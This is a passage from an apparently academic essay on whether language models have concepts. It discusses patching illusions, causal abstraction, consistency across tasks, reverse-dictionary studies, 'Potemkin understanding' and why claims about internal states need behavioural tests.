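Patching can even succeed along a direction that the model doesn't use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) describes this problem, and a tiny network illustrates it. For an input x, the network has the internal values (x, 0, x). Its output is twice the second value plus the third, so it returns x. The output doesn't use the first value, and the second is always 0, so the output comes entirely from the third.

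Now suppose a researcher patches from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, along the direction halfway between the first two values. The difference between the runs is (4, 0, 4). Its part along that direction is (2, 2, 0), so the patched values are

(1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1),

and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch works perfectly, as if the network stored x along this direction. In fact the first value carries the information and has no effect, while the second has an effect and normally carries no information. The patch connects them. To expose the illusion, the researcher can remove the part of the direction that nothing later reads. That leaves only the second value, which is 0 in both runs, so patching it changes nothing.

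Makelov and colleagues found the same illusion in real language models. They also linked it to fact editing, and this link may explain why edits can work in places where the model doesn't seem to store the fact. The risk is greatest when an algorithm searches for a direction that makes the patch succeed. It is lower in the Dallas experiment because the researchers grouped the features before measuring the effects of the interventions.

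A related problem affects causal abstraction, the most systematic way to argue that a model carries out a particular algorithm. A researcher writes down a simple procedure, such as finding a city's state and then the state's capital, and maps each step to part of the model. Changing a step in the procedure should then have the same result as changing the corresponding part of the model. The Dallas swap is a test of this kind. Sutter and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the map can be as complicated as we like. In one experiment, they got a perfect match with language models that had random weights and couldn't do the task.

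Roughly, this is possible because a network usually gives each text a different activation. A sufficiently complicated map can use the activation to identify the text, compute what the algorithm would do, and produce a new activation that leads to the required output, so the map does the computation. Newman's objection to structural correspondence is similar, since it says that a match means very little when we can choose any relation we like. Researchers can use only linear maps, but then they assume that the model represents the relevant things linearly. Testing the map on new cities and new questions also helps, though a complicated enough map might still pass.

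*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) uses Judea Pearl's distinction between observations, interventions and counterfactuals to set out which claims such experiments support. An intervention supports a claim about how an edit changes some measure of behaviour over the texts tested, but not, by itself, a claim about what the model would have done on a particular text under an untested intervention. Yetman is more optimistic, and compares being able to rerun a model to having a time machine. A rerun shows exactly what happens when certain numbers change. But to conclude that TEXAS caused the answer, we also have to assume that those numbers were the model's state for Texas and nothing else, which a rerun doesn't establish.

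### Results that would count against a concept

If only one of the 16 answers changed in the Texas test, that would be good evidence that the supposed Texas features belong to one memorised sentence, even if a probe could always read "Texas" from them. If four answers changed, all of them about capitals, the features would be part of a mechanism for naming capitals. Someone who thinks concepts are mental representations should then deny that these features are the concept TEXAS. Someone who thinks concepts are abilities could still credit the model with the concept if it answered all 16 questions correctly, even by four different routes.

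The case for the features would also weaken if a random change of the same size had the same effects, or if the features affected the model only at strengths that never occur in normal use. It would weaken most if researchers erased everything they could find about Texas, along every route, and the model still reasoned about Texas as before. They would then have to conclude that the states they had found played no part in the reasoning, and look for others. A single failed erasure would be much weaker evidence, because the model may have backup routes.

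Mixed results would be harder to interpret. If 12 answers changed and the four about the coast didn't, the model might have the concept TEXAS and reach its conclusions about seas in some other way. People's knowledge of geography is patchy too. A conceptual role theorist would have to say which inferences about Texas belong to the concept to decide whether those four failures matter.

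## Whether models use their concepts consistently

Researchers can also look for a shared concept without examining activations, by giving a model several tasks about the same things and checking whether its answers are consistent. Someone with the concept TURTLE will normally say that turtles have shells, rate a turtle as very similar to a tortoise, and choose a tortoise over a hammer when asked which is more like a turtle. If these answers were inconsistent, we would doubt that the person used the same concept in each task.

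### Three tasks, one set of concepts

Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, compared people with GPT-3, a model from 2020, on 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. They used three tasks:

- **Features:** list the features of each item, then say which of all the listed features each item has.
- **Triplets:** choose which of two items is more similar in meaning to a third.
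- **Ratings:** rate the similarity of all 435 pairs on a scale from 1 to 7.

The human features came from an older study of Dutch speakers in Belgium. Eighteen online workers in the United States judged the triplets, and ten rated the pairs. For each task, Suresh and colleagues mapped the 30 items, placing similar ones close together. They then measured how much of the variation in one map's distances another map accounted for.

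| Tasks compared | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Features and triplets | 96% | 72% |
| Features and ratings | 84% | Under 50% |
| Triplets and ratings | 72% | Under 50% |

The people's maps agreed well despite the differences in task, language and country. GPT-3's maps did not, but most of the disagreement involved its ratings. The maps from its features and triplets agreed with each other as well as those from people's triplets and ratings did, and each was close to the corresponding human map (89 and 80 per cent). GPT-3 may have had a fairly stable grasp of how the items relate but been bad at expressing similarity as a number.

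Suresh and colleagues suggest that transformers may lack the common core of knowledge that people seem to rely on and that context hardly affects, because a transformer computes its activation for a word from the surrounding text. But a model with this architecture could still retrieve the same information about turtles in every context. The human maps also pool many people's answers, which evens out individual mistakes, and the study doesn't show how well one person's answers agree across the three tasks.

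When some models reasoned in writing first, their maps became more like people's, but only some of them became more consistent with themselves. The similarity structure of Llama 3 70B, a later model, changes little once its prompt contains about two dozen examples. This is some evidence of a stable core, but those prompts all set the same task.

### From a description to a word

That task was a reverse dictionary, in which the model reads a description such as "a small very thin pancake" and must supply the word "crepe". Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave it to 15 open models in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, using descriptions of 1,854 kinds of object. On a separate set of 200 descriptions, Llama 2 13B found the right word 74 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for an older model trained specifically for the task.

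The models did much better when the prompt began with examples of descriptions matched to words. Average accuracy was about 25 per cent lower when the researchers simply asked what the described thing was called than when the prompt included 24 examples. Testing the models with only the plain question would have underestimated what they could do.

The researchers could also assign about 90 per cent of the objects to the right category using the activation from which each model produced its answer. The figure was 60 to 85 per cent when they used the corresponding activation from a task in which the model only had to repeat a word. Probes could also predict many features of the objects, but they did better with an object's kind and with encyclopedic facts than with its appearance. This fits the view that a text-only model acquires only part of a concept's role.

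Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether Llama 3 70B was just looking up descriptions in its prompt. They included a misleading example that paired the description they would ask about with a random letter or word. When this was the only example, the model copied that letter or word. As they added correct examples about other objects, the model increasingly ignored the misleading one and gave the right word. So it wasn't just matching a description to an identical one in the prompt.

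The model might still have been matching descriptions to dictionary entries in its training data. In the 2024 study, shuffling the words in the descriptions lowered performance by only 18 per cent. "Wolf", "domesticated" and "descendant" suggest a dog in any order, so a model could often succeed without working out how the words combine. A harder test would use pairs such as "a company that a person works for" and "a person that works for a company". Both contain the same words, but the first describes an employer and the second an employee.

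The reverse dictionary task can also underestimate a model's grasp of concepts. A person who can describe a porcupine and knows to keep the dog away from it, but can't remember the word, still has the concept PORCUPINE, because finding the word is only one part of the concept's role. Xu and colleagues found that models with a similarity structure closer to Llama 3 70B's did better on other tests of language and reasoning (a correlation of 0.83), which suggests that the structure matters beyond this task. But larger models tend to do better at most things, so size could explain part of the correlation.

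### Defining a concept and then misapplying it

GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplied a word that didn't rhyme, then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) named this kind of failure after the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

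They start from the reason why exams work for people. Someone who wrongly thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define haikus wrongly, write them wrongly and misjudge other people's in the same way. Because human misunderstandings are few and orderly, a handful of questions can detect them. Let *f* be someone's interpretation of a concept, a function that gives 1 to the uses they consider valid and 0 to the rest, and let *f*\* be the correct interpretation. A set of questions S is a keystone if it is the smallest set for which the following holds of every interpretation that a person might have:

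if *f*(x) = *f*\*(x) for all x in S, then *f* = *f*\*.

A model has potemkin understanding of a concept if it correctly answers a set of questions that people can all get right only by understanding the concept, but its own interpretation of the concept is wrong. An exam designed for people would then be a bad test of whether the model understands the concept.

Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as their keystones. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models then had to say whether something was an example of the concept, produce an example under certain constraints, and edit a text so that it became or stopped being an example. They defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. The table shows how often they went wrong on the other tasks after giving a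 correct definition. The last column shows self-disagreement, which comes from a separate test in which a model produced an example or a non-example and later had to say which it was. The paper doubles the rates for classifying and self-disagreement so that guessing scores 1, but the table gives the rates before doubling.

| Model | Wrong when classifying | Wrong when producing | Wrong when editing | Disagrees with itself |
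|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
| Average of all models tested | 27.5% | 40% | 40% | 11% |

In another test, the models wrote their own follow-up questions, answered them, and graded the answers. Claude, for example, correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked the answer wrong. Overall, 31 per cent of the grades were wrong, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But since each model wrote its own questions, a model could score badly just by writing harder ones.

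The LessWrong post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that people also memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the study should have measured how often. This is a serious gap, because Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of errors that someone who understood the concept wouldn't make, but didn't give people the same tasks. Their formal definition is also too strict for real people. Someone who classifies sonnets correctly 95 per cent of the time, with independent errors, has only a 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36 per cent chance of getting 20 in a row right. On a literal reading of the definition, this person's interpretation differs from the correct one.

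The researchers partly answer the point about memorised definitions. When they also required a model to classify several examples correctly before crediting it with passing the keystone, its success on further examples improved only modestly. The ease of memorising definitions therefore explains at most part of the problem.

The models in the study are now old, but related gaps remain in some newer ones. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compares how well models judge whether an answer is acceptable with how well they list the acceptable answers. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 judged 93 to 96 per cent of answers correctly on one kind of problem, but did worse at listing the acceptable ones, by 26 points for GPT-5.1 and 8 for Claude. On numerical problems, the gap was 4 points for GPT-5.1 and 14 for Claude. People have a similar gap. Most Europeans would recognise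 far more American states than they could list, and nobody concludes that they lack the concept AMERICAN STATE.

A gap in reasoning about other minds is harder to excuse, because the inference from what people know to what they will do is surely central to the role of KNOWLEDGE. If Ana buys an unopened carton of milk that has gone sour, a model might say correctly that she doesn't know it is sour, yet predict that she will take it back to the shop before opening it. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reports that on one set of stories, models were 21 to 72 percentage points better at questions about what a character knows or believes than at questions that required applying this to behaviour. But on another set the gap was at most 8.5 points, and on a third, one model did better at the applied questions.

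### No concept, a different concept or a lapse

Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, what the speaker does with it on a particular occasion. A tired speaker who loses track of a long sentence still knows the grammar. Similarly, a model that defines a concept correctly and then misapplies it might have the concept but fail to use it. It might instead have a slightly different concept, or have memorised the definition without having any concept, and each explanation predicts different errors.

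If a model has a different concept from ours, its errors should be consistent, like those of the person who miscounts the syllables in a haiku. Its examples should fit its own judgements even when both are wrong. DeepSeek-R1 comes closest to this pattern, since it made many mistakes but almost never contradicted itself when judging its own examples. But a person with a different concept would usually define the term differently too, and R1's definitions were mostly right.

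If a mistake is a lapse, the model should be able to recognise or avoid it under better conditions. GPT-4o's failed rhyme looks like a lapse, because the model could tell that the word didn't rhyme. Similarly, plenty of people who know what a sonnet is can't write a good one. The gap in reasoning about other minds also narrowed when researchers changed the prompt, which suggests that the models already had some of the competence. Improvement after a reminder such as "think carefully" is better evidence of this than improvement after "remember that Ana can't see inside the carton", which supplies part of the inference that the model is supposed to make.

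A model most plausibly lacks a concept when its answers change with irrelevant details of wording, extra time doesn't help, and its definition of the concept is unconnected to its other answers. We judge students similarly. A student who defines a dominant strategy correctly but misses one in an exam may only have been in a hurry. If the student still can't find one the next day, with plenty of time and several easy examples, the teacher will suspect that they have memorised the definition.

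In people, a good explanation is usually a reliable sign of other abilities. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that we can't assume this about language models. They compare a model to a jury whose members change every day and communicate only through notes left on a table. Some jurors are experts and others just count how often a name comes up, but the jury must give a single verdict. Similarly, a model may give a good answer by using crude shortcuts, or a bad one because other mechanisms overrode a sound procedure.

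If Queloz and Beckmann are right, a model's failure to apply a concept is weaker evidence that it lacks the concept than the same failure would be in a person, and a correct definition is weaker evidence that it has the concept. Someone who thinks models have concepts could say that the sound procedure contains the concept and that the interference is a lapse. But a conceptual role theorist would need a reason to include the procedure's effects in the concept's role and exclude the interference. This is Kripke's problem about mistakes again, and it is easier to answer if interference is rare enough that the procedure produces the right inferences in most circumstances. If a model applies a concept correctly only when a researcher suppresses all its other processes, it has a useful component, but we have little reason to say that the model as a whole has the concept.

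The abstract of *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* suggests that the unusual failures of current models may reveal something essential to what we mean by "concept" that earlier research mostly overlooked. Consistency across tasks is a plausible candidate. Psychologists didn't need to make it a condition for having a concept as long as everyone they tested was fairly consistent. If a concept is a reusable constituent of thought, having one requires some consistency, because a state used only to give definitions isn't being reused. The condition can't require perfect consistency, since people would fail it too.

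### Why findings about internal states need behaviour

A probe may find a direction that separates true sentences from false ones. Friedman and Duede (2026) point out in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that the same direction might track what experts believe or what sounds reasonable, because these mostly coincide with the truth in the sentences that researchers use. They cite an earlier study in which a probe trained on affirmative sentences failed on negated ones, so it had not found a direction that tracks truth in general.

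Friedman and Duede's main example is belief. A defence lawyer may accept that a client is innocent for the purposes of the trial without believing it. In court, this acceptance affects what the lawyer says and has to fit with the rest of the defence, just as a belief would. To tell the two apart, we have to see what the lawyer does elsewhere, such as whether they would leave the client alone with their savings. Belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across contexts, while acceptance varies with what is practically at stake. A probe trained on a list of true and false sentences can't detect this difference. Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to test behaviour under many combinations of evidence and stakes, and to interpret internal states in light of the results.

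Friedman and Duede write about beliefs, desires and intentions, but their argument extends to concepts. A state that responds to "dog" in ordinary text could play the role of DOG or of PET. To find out which, a researcher would have to test how the model reasons about wild dogs and pet rabbits. The evidence for what Claude's Texas features represent already depends on behaviour in this way, since it is largely what Claude writes after researchers change those features. Friedman and Duede's argument is a reason to make such tests much broader.

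Behaviour alone has the opposite weakness, because a model that had memorised each answer separately could give the same answers as one that relied on a common state. New questions can make memorisation a less likely explanation, but it is hard to be sure that a question is new to a model trained on much of the internet. An intervention like the Texas swap tests more directly whether the answers depend on a common state.

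This reply doesn't refute Friedman and Duede, who accept that internal evidence is useful. Behaviour shows what pattern a theory of the model has to explain, and internal evidence shows whether a common state produces that pattern.

### Using a map and making one

Even perfect use of a concept doesn't show that the system could have acquired it. Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, illustrates this with two systems that have the same map of six places. Each system can find any route on the map, including routes nobody has asked about before, so neither is just retrieving stored answers. Wu then gives both systems reports of which of the 15 possible connections between the six places exist in a different environment. One system builds a new map from the reports, while the other keeps its old map and can't make a new one. No question about the original map could have revealed this difference.

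Wu's other example is closer to ordinary concepts. A device can have any combination of a trigger, a gate, a shield and a charge, and the system has to discover which of six rules defines a new category:

- It has both a trigger and a charge.
- It has a charge, together with a trigger, a gate or both.
- It has a trigger but lacks a shield.
- It lacks a shield but has a trigger, a gate or both.
- It has a charge but lacks a shield.
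- It has two or more of these three parts: a trigger, a gate, a charge.

Suppose the system learns that a device with a gate, a shield and a charge but no trigger belongs to the category. Only the second and last rules allow this. If it then learns that a device with a trigger and a gate but no charge doesn't belong, only the second rule remains. A system that can draw these conclusions has acquired the category from examples. Another system might apply the rule perfectly once someone states it, but be unable to work it out from examples.

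Wu distinguishes tracking something, applying a concept, acquiring one from a description, acquiring one from observations, and keeping it for later use. Evidence for one of these abilities isn't necessarily evidence for the others. The reverse-dictionary studies, for instance, mostly show that models can identify concepts they had already learned, such as MOON. Models acquire concepts during training, which has normally finished before a conversation starts. It is a separate question whether a trained model can acquire new concepts from its prompt.

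*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) provides some evidence that conceptual role semantics can justify saying that language models have concepts. Models had to work out the rules of imaginary worlds with altered physics, then formulate and organise them. Claude Opus 4.7 passed every part in three of five trials, GPT-5.5 in two and Gemini 3.1 Pro in one. GPT-5.5 got the content of the rules right in all five trials but organised them badly in three. With so few trials, the differences between the models mean little, but the successes suggest that some models can go beyond applying the physics they learned in training.

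Wu leaves open whether a system needs any of these abilities to have a concept. Human cases suggest that it doesn't need the ability to acquire new concepts. Some people with severe amnesia can hardly learn the meaning of a new word, yet they still know what dogs and postage stamps are. A model is in a somewhat similar position if it works out a new category during a conversation and loses it when the conversation ends. Losing the category counts against saying that the model has gained a lasting concept, but not against saying that it already had others.
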